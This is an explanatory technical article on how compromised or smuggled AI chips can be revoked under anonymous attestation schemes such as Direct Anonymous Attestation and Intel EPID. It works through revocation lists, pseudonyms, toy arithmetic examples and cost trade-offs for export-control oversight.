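# Revoking compromised or diverted AI chips under anonymous attestation

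## What chip attestation is and why hiding the chip makes revocation hard

Attestation is a procedure in which a chip proves to a remote party that it is genuine and reports its state. The chip signs the report with a secret key, called the attestation key. A bank can use such reports to refuse business with a machine in doubtful condition, and a cloud customer can check what software a server runs before sending it data. More recently, AI policy researchers have proposed that governments use attestation to keep track of the specialised processors (AI chips, or accelerators) that train and run large AI models.

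Revoking a chip means withdrawing trust from it. This is routine when each signature identifies the chip that made it. But to protect the owner's privacy, some attestation schemes hide which chip signed. Anyone who wants to exclude a particular chip then has to do so without being able to tell which signatures came from it.

### A key in the chip and a signed report

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in an attestation for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. In a typical exchange, the verifier, which decides whether to accept the chip's report, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip measures its firmware and software, puts the measurements and the random number into a report, and signs the report with its attestation key. The verifier checks the signature,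 confirms that the random number is the one it sent (so that nobody can replay an old report), and compares the measurements with the values it expects. According to Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*, the results for Intel processors cover the software's identity, the mode in which it runs, and an assessment of possible tampering. If these checks pass, the verifier can open an encrypted channel and send secrets such as passwords through it.

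A valid signature shows only that somebody holds a key. The verifier also needs a reason to believe that the key is inside a real chip, so an issuer, usually the chip's maker, vouches for the key. The issuer can generate the key in the factory and copy it onto the chip, or it can let the chip generate its own key and release only the public half. If the chip generates the key, not even the maker has a copy of the private half to put on a blacklist.

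Attestation depends on the key staying secret inside the chip. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases even the device's owner must not be able to extract the key, since an owner who had it could forge reports.

### Revocation by serial number

In ordinary attestation, the issuer vouches for each key with a certificate, a small signed file that binds one public key to one named holder and carries a serial number. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, 2008) describes the standard way to revoke a certificate. The issuer publishes a signed, time-stamped list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates and replaces it every hour, day or week. A verifier that receives a signature checks the certificate, fetches a recent copy of the list and rejects the signature if the certificate's serial number is on it. Any server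 can distribute the list, even an untrustworthy one, because the issuer's signature protects the contents. However, a verifier may keep accepting a bad certificate until the next list comes out.

To revoke a certificate, the authority only needs to know its serial number. It does not have to possess the key or prove that anyone stole it. Cooper's grounds for revocation include a compromised key, a suspected compromise, and a change in the holder's relation to the authority, such as an employee leaving the organisation. In the employee's case, the authority can revoke the certificate even though nothing is wrong with the key.

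If a signature doesn't include the chip's serial number, the verifier has nothing to look up on a revocation list. Replacing the serial number with another fixed value would not keep the chip anonymous, because any value that stays the same across reports works as a serial number. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) describes this as an inherent conflict between privacy and the usual list of revoked credentials. The paper also notes that many papers on anonymous credentials avoid the problem of revocation, even though lost devices and rule violations make it a routine need.

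### One public key for many chips

The mathematics behind anonymous attestation comes from group signatures, which cryptographers introduced in 1991. A group has one public key, and each member has a different secret key for signing. A verifier can use the public key to check that some member of the group made a signature, but learns nothing about which one. In anonymous attestation, the members are chips, and the group might be every genuine security chip of a certain make.

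A chip joins the group through enrolment (the papers call it Join), a protocol in which the issuer gives it a group credential. The issuer identifies the chip during enrolment so that it doesn't give credentials to fakes. The chip is anonymous only afterwards. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), a scheme for the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in personal computers. The chip re-randomises its credential before each use, so the issuer cannot match a report to the credential it issued, even if it colludes with the verifier.

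The chip stays anonymous only if the group is large and nothing else in the report singles it out. A signature from a group of three hides very little, and a configuration found nowhere else would identify the chip. According to the draft, "The anonymity property of DAA makes revocation difficult." The IETF has not published the draft as a standard. Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2026) posted their latest revision in March 2026, and it expired six months later.

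Anonymous attestation usually aims to hide the chip owner's identity and also to make signatures unlinkable, meaning that nobody can tell whether the same chip made two of them. If every report from one chip carried the same meaningless tag, a verifier would not learn whose chip it was, but could collect the reports into a history. If the owner's identity were then revealed with even one report, the whole history would be tied to them. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007), which introduced the EPID scheme Intel later built into its chips, gives the example of a driving licence with a chip in it. A restaurant checks a guest's age on two consecutive nights and cannot tell that it has seen the same licence twice.

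Unlinkability is the main reason revocation is hard. If all of a chip's signatures carried the same meaningless tag, a verifier could block that tag without knowing whose it was. With unlinkable signatures, the verifier cannot recognise a chip it rejected yesterday. The issuer cannot help much either, even if it learns which chip to revoke. As Brickell and Li point out, the issuer in direct anonymous attestation (DAA) sees the chip's identity at enrolment but never its secret key, so it cannot later pick out that chip's signatures.

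Many group signature schemes address this with a feature called opening. A manager holds an extra key that reveals who made a given signature, so a verifier with a suspicious signature can ask the manager to identify the signer, and the two can then exclude that signer. Anonymous attestation schemes deliberately omit opening. Brickell and Li object that a manager who can open signatures can trace any user without the user finding out. In their scheme, users can see the revocation list, and a user who is not on it can be sure that nobody, including the issuer, can trace them.

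Jeudy and Sanders also raise a practical objection. A service that wants to exclude a misbehaving member could not hold the opening key itself, because that would end all privacy, so every exclusion would have to pass through a central authority. These arguments concern private individuals, but a government that licenses AI chip exports might well consider a supervised power to open signatures an acceptable trade-off, though chip owners would then have to trust the authority with the origin of every report.

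Jeudy and Sanders sort revocation methods into three approaches. The first withdraws the group's keys and makes every honest member enrol again. In the second, an authority publishes a token for each excluded member that lets verifiers recognise that member's signatures, but the token also works on signatures made before the exclusion. In the third, each signer attaches a proof that it is still a permitted member, which adds work for chips that have not been revoked.

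### Compromised chips and diverted chips

A chip can deserve exclusion for two quite different reasons, and a method that deals with one may be useless against the other.

A compromised chip is one whose attestation key somebody has extracted. Any ordinary computer with a copy of that key can produce a report that describes a genuine chip in perfect condition, even though the computer has no protected hardware. Under a fully unlinkable scheme the verifier cannot detect the copying, because a thousand reports signed with one stolen key look the same as reports from a thousand different chips. Extraction may require opening the package, disturbing the power supply or measuring electrical emissions, and makers of high-security chips build in defences against all of these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) nonetheless rates existing AI chips as likely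 insecure against the most capable states, though it notes that it is difficult to be confident about this.

A diverted chip is a genuine chip that has reached a place or user it was not licensed for. In AI chip smuggling, for example, a maker sells an accelerator to an approved cloud company in one country, and a broker then ships it to a forbidden buyer in another. The chip's attestation report is still accurate, because the hardware is genuine, the firmware is correct, and a standard report need not include the location or owner. The key has never left the chip, so nobody has a copy to put on a blacklist. Investigators may well have the serial number from a shipping record or a seized invoice, but an anonymous signature contains no serial number to compare it with.

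Evidence of a chip's location has to come from another source, and it tends to help honest owners more than it exposes smugglers. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests one method, which times signals between a rented accelerator and computers at known positions. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a short round trip proves that the accelerator is nearby, but a long one does not prove that it is far away, since the operator can always add delay. Using 167 of these computers, the method placed one NVIDIA V100 within 270 kilometres of its declared site, and it located a newer B200 to within 44 kilometres. A cooperative owner can therefore show that a chip is where it should be. A smuggler's failure to do so is grounds for suspicion, but it does not identify which chip to revoke.

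A chip can also be both diverted and compromised. A forbidden buyer has physical access to the chip and can spend as long as he likes trying to extract its key.

### What the owner wants to hide and the overseer wants to exclude

Brickell and Li were concerned with the privacy of people, such as laptop users and holders of driving licences, but a company that runs many accelerators has other secrets to protect. If each report identifies its chip, a verifier who receives enough reports can count the chips and estimate the size of the fleet. If the certificates also show the chip's model, the verifier learns the make-up of the fleet. If the same chip appears in different customers' jobs, the verifier can start to work out which customers use which machines. These are commercial secrets, and for a government's own machines they may be military ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*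 (2026) describes the resulting tension for any inspection system, which must give a regulator enough evidence of compliance without exposing commercial or national-security information. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* counts the erosion of personal privacy among the worst ways AI governance could fail.

An overseer, such as an export-control office or a treaty body, by contrast wants to reject forged reports and ensure that controlled chips run only in approved jurisdictions. Anonymity would make both harder. NVIDIA's and AMD's data-centre chips currently attest with identifiable keys, so the conflict would arise for them only if a later design made attestation anonymous.

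### Rejecting a report does not stop the chip

In Brickell and Li's security model, revoking a member, here a chip, only makes verifiers reject what it signs from then on. The chip can check the revocation list, detect that it is listed and stop signing, with no further consequence, and it can still compute. A smuggler therefore loses nothing when the maker revokes his chips if he runs a freely downloadable AI model on his own network and never has to show anyone a report.

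Revocation hurts a chip's holder only if the holder wants something that requires an accepted attestation report. In the architecture Birkholz and colleagues describe, for example, a manufacturer can ship an AI model encrypted and release the decryption key only after a successful attestation, and a network can admit only devices that attest properly. They also describe a watchdog, a protected timer that forces a device to reboot unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. The watchdog is meant to free machines from malware that blocks updates, but the same mechanism could in principle make an AI chip unusable once a verifier stopped approving it.

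Controlling a chip's use takes extra hardware or firmware, and the designs treat it as a separate task from attestation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which describes hardware for making checkable promises about AI workloads, lists control over the accelerator's use and access to workload data as separate requirements. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each accelerator, so that a thief or smuggler could not defeat the off-switch by attacking a single point.

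### Four questions for every method

Methods of revocation differ on four points, and the ordinary certificate with its serial number gives a baseline for each.

1. What must the revoker know? Depending on the scheme, it may need the extracted key itself, an old signature or a record from enrolment. For an ordinary certificate the serial number is enough.
2. Who pays? The work can fall on the verifier, on the issuer or on every honest chip in the group. With certificates the authority maintains a list, the verifier looks up a number, and honest chips do nothing.
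3. What privacy is lost? Certificates give up all of it, for every chip, from the first report onward and whether or not anyone ever revokes anything.
4. Does the method work on a diverted chip? Certificates do, provided that somebody finds out which chip went astray and that its new holder needs a verifier's approval for something.

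## Trusted Platform Modules: revoking a chip by publishing its extracted key

Every Trusted Platform Module (TPM) has a permanent key pair called the endorsement key, which its manufacturer certifies. Signing attestation reports with this key would identify the chip every time. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specification, therefore looked for a way to keep the chip anonymous.

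*Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes two simpler designs, one of which puts the same secret key in every TPM. All chips then look alike, but once someone extracts and publishes the key, verifiers can no longer tell a real TPM from a fake.

The other, which the group adopted first, relies on a trusted third party called a privacy certification authority (Privacy CA). The TPM generates a fresh signing key, sends the public half to the authority and authenticates itself with its endorsement key. The authority checks the endorsement key against its list of valid chips and certifies the fresh key, which is all the verifier sees. Revocation is simple. The authority can strike an extracted endorsement key off its list and refuse a chip that makes suspiciously many requests. Since it recognises every chip, it could presumably also refuse one reported stolen.

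However, the authority has to take part in every transaction, so it must always be online and yet as secure as authorities that normally work offline. If it colludes with a verifier, or its records leak, the verifier can identify the chip. Camenisch, in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004), adds that it was unclear who would provide such a service.

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) in 2004, and the Trusted Computing Group included it in version 1.2 of the TPM specification. DAA needs no third party after enrolment. It is meant to ensure that only an enrolled chip can sign, and that nobody can link a signature to an enrolment, or to another signature unless both share a basename. It is also meant to let a verifier who has a chip's extracted secrets recognise signatures made with them. The first chips with DAA appeared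 around 2007. Ten years later, *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, said that millions of chips implemented it, though that figure doesn't show how many owners used it.

### How a chip signs

At enrolment the chip picks a random secret number f, which is its attestation key. It sends the issuer a commitment to f (a value that fixes f without disclosing it) and authenticates itself with its endorsement key. The issuer then signs the hidden number. The result is a credential made up of three numbers, A, e and v, that satisfy

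A^e · R^f · S^v = Z (mod n)

where R, S, Z and n come from the issuer's public key, and "mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. As far as anyone knows, producing such a credential takes the prime factors of n, which only the issuer has. The issuer therefore vouches for f without ever seeing it.

To sign a report, the chip takes a number B, called the base, and computes K = B^f. It sends B and K with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the exponent in K is the same f that appears in a valid credential and discloses nothing else. Without this proof, a cheater could compute K with a different exponent and escape any later check.

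In a toy example that uses remainders modulo 23, let f = 7 and B = 3. Then 3^7 is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the chip sends K = 2.

To prove that it has the exponent, 7, the chip picks a random number, say 4, and computes 3^4, which is 12 modulo 23. It then receives a challenge, say 2, and answers 4 − 2 × 7 = −10, which is equivalent to 1 because the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23. The verifier computes 3^1 × 2^2 and gets 12 again, as expected. The random 4 hides the 7 from the verifier. In a real signature, the challenge is a hash (a short digest) of the message and the chip's first result (12 here), which ties the proof to the message. A longer proof of the same kind covers the credential.

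If the chip signs again with B = 2, it sends K = 13, because 2^7 = 128 leaves a remainder of 13. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trying every exponent. Camenisch suggests a modulus of 1,632 bits and a secret of about 208 bits, at which size nobody can work back from K to f or tell that the pairs (3, 2) and (2, 13) came from one chip.

### Checking signatures against a list of extracted keys

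Suppose a thief breaks into this chip and posts its key, 7, online. A verifier adds 7 to its private-key revocation list. When a signature arrives with B = 3 and K = 2, the verifier computes 3^7, gets 2, and rejects the signature because the result matches K. An honest chip with f = 5 sends K = 13 under the same base, since 3^5 = 243 leaves a remainder of 13. Its signature passes the revocation check because 13 doesn't match the 2 computed from the revoked key.

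The verifier repeats this calculation for every key on the list. *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (Brickell and Li, 2010) describes a scheme that uses the same check, which takes one exponentiation (raising a number to a large power) per entry. The chip does no extra work and never receives the list. Cryptographers call this verifier-local revocation. Without the list, checking a signature in this scheme takes three exponentiations and one pairing, a heavier operation. A list of ten keys adds ten exponentiations, and a list of 10,000 would be a real burden for a busy server.

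Camenisch expected the list of extracted keys to stay short. Brickell and Li agreed, reasoning that extracting a key takes a physical attack and that such attacks don't scale. Key extractions from 2018 onwards tested that assumption. A verifier can also check stored signatures against a key published months later, because the chip's signature doesn't depend on the list.

Anyone who has f, A, e and v can check a leaked key before listing it by putting these values into the equation above. If the equation holds, the issuer certified that key. Camenisch concludes that the blacklist, unlike a list of certificate serial numbers, does not need an authority to certify it. In Brickell and Li's scheme, a revocation manager does the equivalent check before adding an entry. Without such a test, someone could fill the list with invented numbers. These would almost certainly match no genuine chip, but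 every verifier would have to compute one more exponentiation per signature for each of them.

Later designs kept this kind of list. For example, *Scrappy* (2023), a protocol that builds on DAA to limit how often anonymous users can perform an action, defines its revocation list as a list of private keys.

### Keys that nobody finds

Revoking a key this way depends on somebody finding f, since the issuer has no copy. Some attackers will post a key online to show off or to let others use it. A seller of pirate software that attests on the customer's own machine has to include the key in every copy, so an investigator can buy a copy and extract the key. But Brickell and Li point out that if an attacker keeps an extracted key secret, a verifier that accepts random bases has no way to revoke it.

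Brickell and Li give the example of a server that issues each genuine device its own key for playing protected films. An attacker extracts one device's attestation key, uses it to obtain a film key, and builds only the film key into a program for copying films. Investigators who dismantle the program find the film key and can trace it to the fraudulent signature the attacker used to obtain it. But they still don't know f, the secret part of the attestation key, so they can't add it to the revocation list. Brickell and Li designed EPID so that a revocation manager could revoke a key using only a signature it had produced.

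The list is even less useful against a diverted chip, because its f has never left the hardware. To list the chip, an export-control officer would have to recover it and extract f, and by then the smuggler would no longer have the chip.

The issuer can refuse to enrol the chip again, but the chip's existing credential keeps working until the issuer changes its public key and makes every chip update. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2018) lists this re-keying as the alternative to verifier-local lists for TPM 2.0.

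Brickell and Li did not regard this as a defect. They write that if a device is stolen or changes owner, there is no need to revoke its key, "as it is a valid platform". That makes sense for the film server, since a stolen laptop protects a film as well as it did before. An export-control office, however, objects to the chip's new holder even though the hardware is still valid.

### What a published key reveals about the owner

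Once f is public, anyone can link all signatures made with it, including old ones. Someone who had stored the pairs (3, 2) and (2, 13) could compute 3^7 and 2^7, get 2 and 13, and conclude that one chip made both signatures.

The issuer may also be able to identify the chip. During enrolment, the chip sends the value B^f, where B is a base that belongs to the issuer. The issuer compares this value with earlier ones from the same TPM to limit how many credentials one chip can collect. If the issuer has kept these values, it can compute B^f from the published f, look for a match, and find the endorsement key that the chip's whole history belongs to.

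Brickell and Li write that they intended the linking "to penalize the revoked platform". They also point out that the issuer can't use the linking to spy on people, because it can't list a key it doesn't know. The penalty seems fair when the owner broke into his own chip, as a film pirate would.

Publishing the key f is much harder to justify when a thief or a dishonest repair shop extracted it. The owner has done nothing wrong, yet every website that kept her reports can now join them into one record, and buying a new computer won't undo that. The verifiers can't spare her this, because they need f itself to run the check. There is good reason to revoke the key, since the thief could otherwise go on impersonating her machine. But protecting the verifiers this way harms the victim, because publication lets everyone link her signatures, which only the thief could do before.

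Benoy (2011), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, a talk on work at the US National Security Agency and elsewhere, describes a further complication. If Alice loses control of her key and members can choose their own keys, Eve can obtain Alice's key and enrol with it as a new member before the revocation list has reached everyone. Eve's signatures then link to Alice's. Alice can therefore disown any signature made after her key went on the list, because somebody else could have taken the key from there and enrolled with it. This does not protect the privacy of the signatures she made while only her chip had the key.

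Camenisch and colleagues describe a flaw in the TPM 2.0 interface that let malicious software on the computer link a chip's old signatures without extracting its key. The software gave the chip a base g of its choice. The chip returned E = g^r, where r was a fresh random number, and then answered a challenge c with s = r + c·f, where f was its secret key. Since g^s = E · (g^f)^c, the software could solve for g^f. By repeating this with the base of each old signature, it could recognise the ones this chip had made. The flaw also made f easier to compute, and on a common type of elliptic curve it could reduce security from 128 bits to 85.

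The paper proposes changes to the interface that restore forward anonymity, meaning that a chip's past signatures stay anonymous even if an attacker later takes over the computer. The Trusted Computing Group had already adopted some of these changes when the paper came out. The changes can't help an owner whose f is public, because the pairs of B and K are still in everyone's archives.

### Blocking a chip without its key

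So far the chip has picked B at random each time. DAA also lets a verifier require a named base, meaning that the computer derives B by hashing a basename, such as the verifier's web address. The verifier checks that B was derived this way. K is then the same every time the chip signs for that verifier, so it works as a pseudonym. If the basename hashes to 3, the chip in the toy example always sends K = 2.

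The verifier can block a pseudonym without knowing the secret key f behind it. It can also count how often each pseudonym appears. If one appears 50,000 times in a day, many copies of a single extracted key are probably using it. Counting gives the verifier some chance of catching a thief who overuses f but never publishes it. A thief who stays under the verifier's limit avoids detection this way, and Camenisch leaves the choice of limit to each verifier.

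In *Unforgeable Blinded Credentials*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Finney (2006) expected there to be both a global blacklist of published private keys and local blacklists of pseudonyms that appear suspiciously often at a site. He wrote that, for access to network resources, having a blacklisted TPM would be like having no TPM at all. He also noted that nobody seemed to have worked out the operational details.

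A local block does not carry over to other verifiers. If another site's basename hashes to 2, the same chip sends 13 there, and nobody can convert one pseudonym into the other without f. Benoy therefore notes that verifiers can't share these blacklists. They could if they all used one basename, but K would then amount to a serial number, and Camenisch warns that a fixed base leaves the user almost no privacy. A block also lasts only as long as the basename, so a verifier that changes its basename every day has to start a new blacklist each time. To block a diverted chip, a verifier must first find out which pseudonym belongs to it.

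The main objection to named bases, which Camenisch raises in his 2004 paper, is that they let a verifier link the transactions of honest users and build profiles of them. He considers DAA worse in this respect than the Privacy CA it replaced, because a user could get a new certificate from the Privacy CA for each transaction.

Making basenames narrower can limit the damage. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) uses basenames to set rate limits, because two messages from one user can be linked only if they share a basename. For instance, a survey that put the date in its basename could detect a second answer on the same day but couldn't link answers from different days. However, a chip that the survey blocked one day could return the next.

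Camenisch's own solution separates the counting of access requests from the service itself. The chip first attests under a long-lasting named base to a checking party, which may be the verifier. If the pseudonym has not appeared too often, the checker issues a one-time certificate. The chip then attests to the service with a random base and presents the certificate. The certificate contains a serial number, which the checker never sees and which lets the service refuse a second use. It also contains the service's name and a hidden value that ties it to the chip, so the owner can't pass it on. Nobody can connect the issuing of a certificate with its use, so the checker learns how often a chip requests access but not what it does with it, and the service can't tell which chip it is serving. The part of DAA that runs inside the TPM doesn't have to change.

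This largely meets the privacy objection, but it requires an extra exchange and a checker that is always online, much as the Privacy CA did. It also loses part of the revocation benefit of named bases. If a chip misbehaves after the service has let it in, the service has only a random base and a used certificate, so it can't tell the checker which pseudonym to block. The checker can still cap how many certificates each chip gets, but neither party can exclude a particular chip for what it did with a certificate.

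## Intel EPID: revoking a chip from a signature or an enrolment record

Under Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), a verifier that had only a signature plainly produced by a stolen key could not exclude that key. An issuer also could not withdraw a chip's credential after learning that somebody had broken into the chip. Brickell and Li designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) in 2007 to handle both cases. EPID keeps DAA's signatures and its list of extracted keys, and adds a list of suspicious signatures and a list of enrolment records.

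Revoking a chip from a signature would have been much easier with an opening authority, which can identify any signer. Brickell and Li rejected one because it could trace people without their knowledge. Without it, nobody can find out which chip made a suspicious signature, so EPID requires every chip that signs later to prove that it did not make that signature. The chip that made it cannot produce this proof, but all the others must do the extra work of producing it.

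Brickell and Li compare their approach with earlier ways of revoking group members. Emmanuel Bresson and Jacques Stern also required signers to prove that they were not on a list, but the group manager had to open a signature before it could add the signer to the list. Giuseppe Ateniese, Dawn Song and Gene Tsudik kept the signer's work constant regardless of the list's length, but their method required about a hundred times too much computation. A method by Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya also kept the work constant, but every member had to update its key whenever anyone joined or left. That would be awkward for chips, which may be switched off in a warehouse for months.

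### Proving that a chip did not make a listed signature

Every EPID signature contains a base B and the value K = B^f, where f is the chip's secret. A verifier that distrusts a signer sends the signature and the evidence against the signer to a revocation manager. The manager checks the evidence, confirms that a group member made the signature, and adds (B, K) to the signature-based revocation list. Without the second check, a malicious verifier could fill the list with arbitrary pairs.

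Brickell and Li's slide presentation *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)* gives an example of good evidence that resembles the film key found in a copying program. A customer's device registers a login key with a bank, and investigators later find that login key in malware.

The manager signs the list and publishes it, and a verifier sends the latest copy to the chip along with its challenge. For each entry (Bi, Ki), the chip then does the following:

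1. It picks a random number x and computes U = Bi^x and V = Ki^x.
2. It computes W = U^f with its own secret f.
3. It sends U, V and W with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same x in U and V, and that the f in W is also the f in its signature.

The verifier checks the proof and rejects the signature if V equals W. This works because Ki = Bi^fi, where fi is the listed chip's secret. V is therefore Bi^(x · fi) and W is Bi^(x · f), so the two are equal only if f = fi.

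In the toy example modulo 23, the chip with f = 7 signed under the base 3 and sent K = 2, so the list contains the entry (3, 2). A later signer picks x = 4 and computes U = 3^4, which is 12, and V = 2^4, which is 16. If the signer is the honest chip with f = 5, it gets W = 12^5, which is 18, and passes because W differs from V. If the signer is the revoked chip, it gets W = 12^7, which is 16, and the verifier rejects it because W equals V.

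The random x prevents an honest chip's signatures from being linked to each other. Without it, the chip would have to send 3^5 = 13 to show that its value under the base 3 is not 2. It would send 13 with every signature while that entry remained on the list, so the number would act as a serial number. With a fresh x for each signature, U, V and W look like random numbers to anyone who does not know f.

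The proof in the last step prevents a revoked chip from cheating by computing W with some other exponent. Suppose the honest chip signs under the base 9, so its own K is 9^5, or 8. It picks two random masks, 2 to hide x and 3 to hide f, and computes the first results below. The challenge is 2, so it answers 2 − 2 × 4 = −6 for x and 3 − 2 × 5 = −7 for f. These are equivalent to 5 and 4, because powers in this example repeat every 11 steps.

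| What the chip claims | First result | What the verifier computes |
|---|---|---|
| U = 3^x | 3^2 = 9 | 3^5 × 12^2 = 9 |
| V = 2^x | 2^2 = 4 | 2^5 × 16^2 = 4 |
| W = 12^f | 12^3 = 3 | 12^4 × 18^2 = 3 |
| K = 9^f | 9^3 = 16 | 9^4 × 8^2 = 16 |

The verifier uses the answer 5 in the first two rows and the answer 4 in the last two. A chip that used different secrets in W and K could not give one answer that fitted both rows unless it guessed the challenge correctly.

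A listed chip can find its own entry by checking whether Bi^f equals Ki, and stop before it signs. According to Brickell and Li, the verifier then cannot tell a revoked member from someone who was never a member.

An entry on this list applies at every verifier, whereas a block on a DAA pseudonym is local. If the bank has its customer's pseudonym put on the common list, the customer's device must use the bank's base to prove to a film server that the pseudonym is not its own. The film server doesn't need to share a basename with the bank, and honest customers of both remain unlinkable.

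Listing a signature also keeps the signer's earlier signatures anonymous. To match the entry (3, 2) with an old signature, someone would have to determine whether the same secret produced both, and nobody knows how to do that with numbers of realistic size. This protects the victim of a theft, whose earlier signatures would lose their anonymity if f were published.

A verifier cannot check a stored signature against a newer signature list, because the signature contains proofs only against the entries that existed when the chip made it (Brickell and Li, 2010). A bank that opened ten accounts for a stolen key last month cannot find them using an entry added today, though it could if somebody published f.

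### Revoking a chip by its enrolment record

Brickell and Li added the issuer-based revocation list in 2007 for cases where the issuer knows which chip it wants to exclude but has neither the chip's key nor any of its signatures. For example, an employee may have left the group, or a laboratory may have reported that it opened a chip with a certain serial number.

The list reuses the value K = BI^f, which a DAA issuer already collects at enrolment to limit each chip's credentials. BI is the issuer's own base and is the same for every chip. The chip also proves that the f in K is the hidden number the issuer is about to certify. The issuer knows which chip is enrolling, so it can store K and the proof with the chip's identity.

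Suppose the issuer's base in the toy example is 4. The chip with f = 7 sends 4^7, which is 8 modulo 23, and the chip with f = 5 sends 4^5, which is 12. To exclude the first chip later, the issuer looks up its serial number, finds the value 8, and sends it with the stored proof to the revocation manager, who checks the proof and adds 8 to the list.

Every later signer has to prove that its enrolment value is not 8. A signer that picks x = 3 computes U = 4^3, which is 18, and V = 8^3, which is 6. The chip with f = 5 gets W = 18^5, which is 3, and passes because W differs from V. The revoked chip gets W = 18^7, which is 6, and fails because W equals V.

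All entries share the base 4, so each added entry takes less work here than on the signature-based list. If the issuer also revokes a chip whose enrolment value was 3, the signer keeps its U and W and computes only one new value, V = 3^3, which is 4. The honest chip's W is 3, so it passes this entry too.

The issuer can use the enrolment record to revoke a chip but not to trace its signatures. The issuer knows that 4 raised to this chip's secret gives 8. To tell whether the chip made the signature (2, 13), it would have to check whether the exponent that turns 4 into 8 also turns 2 into 13. With only eleven possible exponents it could try them all, but Brickell and Li use 208-bit secrets. They base the scheme's anonymity on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, a standard conjecture that nobody can efficiently answer this kind of question. The issuer could still list a chip just to see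 whether it stops signing, a danger that later research on hostile lists examines.

The manager checks the stored proof, which keeps the issuer from listing made-up values. An issuer could still enrol invented members and then revoke them, but this would only lengthen the list, not expose anyone. If verifiers don't trust the manager either, Brickell and Li have the manager publish the evidence behind each entry so every verifier can repeat the checks.

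This list suits a diverted chip well. If the issuer kept its enrolment records, a serial number from a smuggler's invoice is enough to revoke the chip, even if the key has never left the hardware. Investigators need no more information than they would to revoke an ordinary certificate, and the other chips stay anonymous. If the smuggler later extracts the key and copies it to another computer, the entry still works, because the copy contains the same f.

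### What the proofs cost honest chips

For each entry on the signature-based list, the chip computes U, V and W and a masked counterpart of each for the proof, which takes six exponentiations. The verifier needs about six as well. For each entry on the issuer-based list, the chip and the verifier each need about two.

Brickell and Li consider a group of 10,000 chips of which at most 2% are revoked, so the list has at most 200 entries. With 200 entries, the chip and the verifier each perform about 1,200 exponentiations per attestation if every entry is a signature, and about 400 if every entry is an enrolment record. If the list instead held 200 extracted keys, the verifier would perform 200 exponentiations and the chip none.

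With the number sizes that Brickell and Li recommend, the proof for each signature entry also adds 638 bytes, so 200 entries add roughly 128 kilobytes to a signature that otherwise takes about 2,800 bytes.

One remedy is to divide the chips into smaller groups, each with its own public key and revocation lists. Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million chips and revoked 2% of them by signature. In a single group, every attestation would need proofs against 20,000 entries, or 120,000 exponentiations on each side. If the manufacturer splits the chips into a hundred groups of 10,000, each attestation needs proofs against only the 200 or so entries from the chip's own group.

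However, the verifier has to know which group's key to use, so every report now reveals the signer's group. Brickell and Li call this a trade-off between privacy and performance. In the example, the signer could be any of 10,000 chips instead of any of a million. How much that matters depends on how the manufacturer fills the groups. If it assigns chips at random, the group number reveals little about the owner. But if it fills groups in order of production, a cloud company that bought 8,000 accelerators from one production run would own most of a group, and anyone who recognised the group number could make a good guess at the customer.

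Brickell and Li's other remedy is to move the unrevoked members to a new group once the list passes a threshold such as 2%. This requires every chip to contact the issuer again.

In 2010 Brickell and Li rebuilt EPID on elliptic curves, which allow much shorter numbers, so the proofs take less computation. For each entry on the signature-based list, the chip now computes three exponentiations and the verifier two, or two and one if they process all the entries together. Brickell and Li's slides give a time of less than 10 milliseconds per listed signature, compared with less than 20 for signing itself. At that rate, 200 entries could take up to two seconds. The chip can do nearly all of this work before it receives the message to sign, which hides much of the delay, but it must already have the list.

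All this overhead grows in proportion to the length of the list. Brickell and Li expect hardware revocation to be rare, so their 2010 comparison with another scheme assumes a list of ten entries, for which the overhead is modest.

### Intact chips can check themselves

Brickell and Li also noticed in 2007 that these proofs are often unnecessary. They distinguish five reasons for revoking a member, and in two of them nobody has tampered with the chip. An intact chip runs its program correctly even when its owner is dishonest, so it can compare its own secret with the list and, if it finds no match, sign a statement saying so.

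| Reason for revocation | What the revoker has | How the check works | Exponentiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody published the chip's key | The key | Verifier tests each signature | Verifier: 1 per entry |
| Issuer suspects that somebody extracted the key | Enrolment record | Chip gives a proof | Both sides: about 2 per entry |
| A suspicious signature points to an extracted key | Signature | Chip gives a proof | Both sides: about 6 per entry |
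| User left the group or membership expired | Enrolment record | Chip checks itself | Chip: 1 for the whole list |
| User abused the service | Signature | Chip checks itself | Chip: 1 per entry |

The saving is largest when a user leaves the group or a membership expires. The chip computes BI^f once and looks for the result among the listed enrolment values, so a list of 10,000 entries requires no more exponentiations than a list of ten. Brickell and Li expected most revocations to be of this kind, and few to involve broken chips. They were thinking of driving licences containing a chip, which an authority revokes when the licence expires or the holder is no longer allowed to drive.

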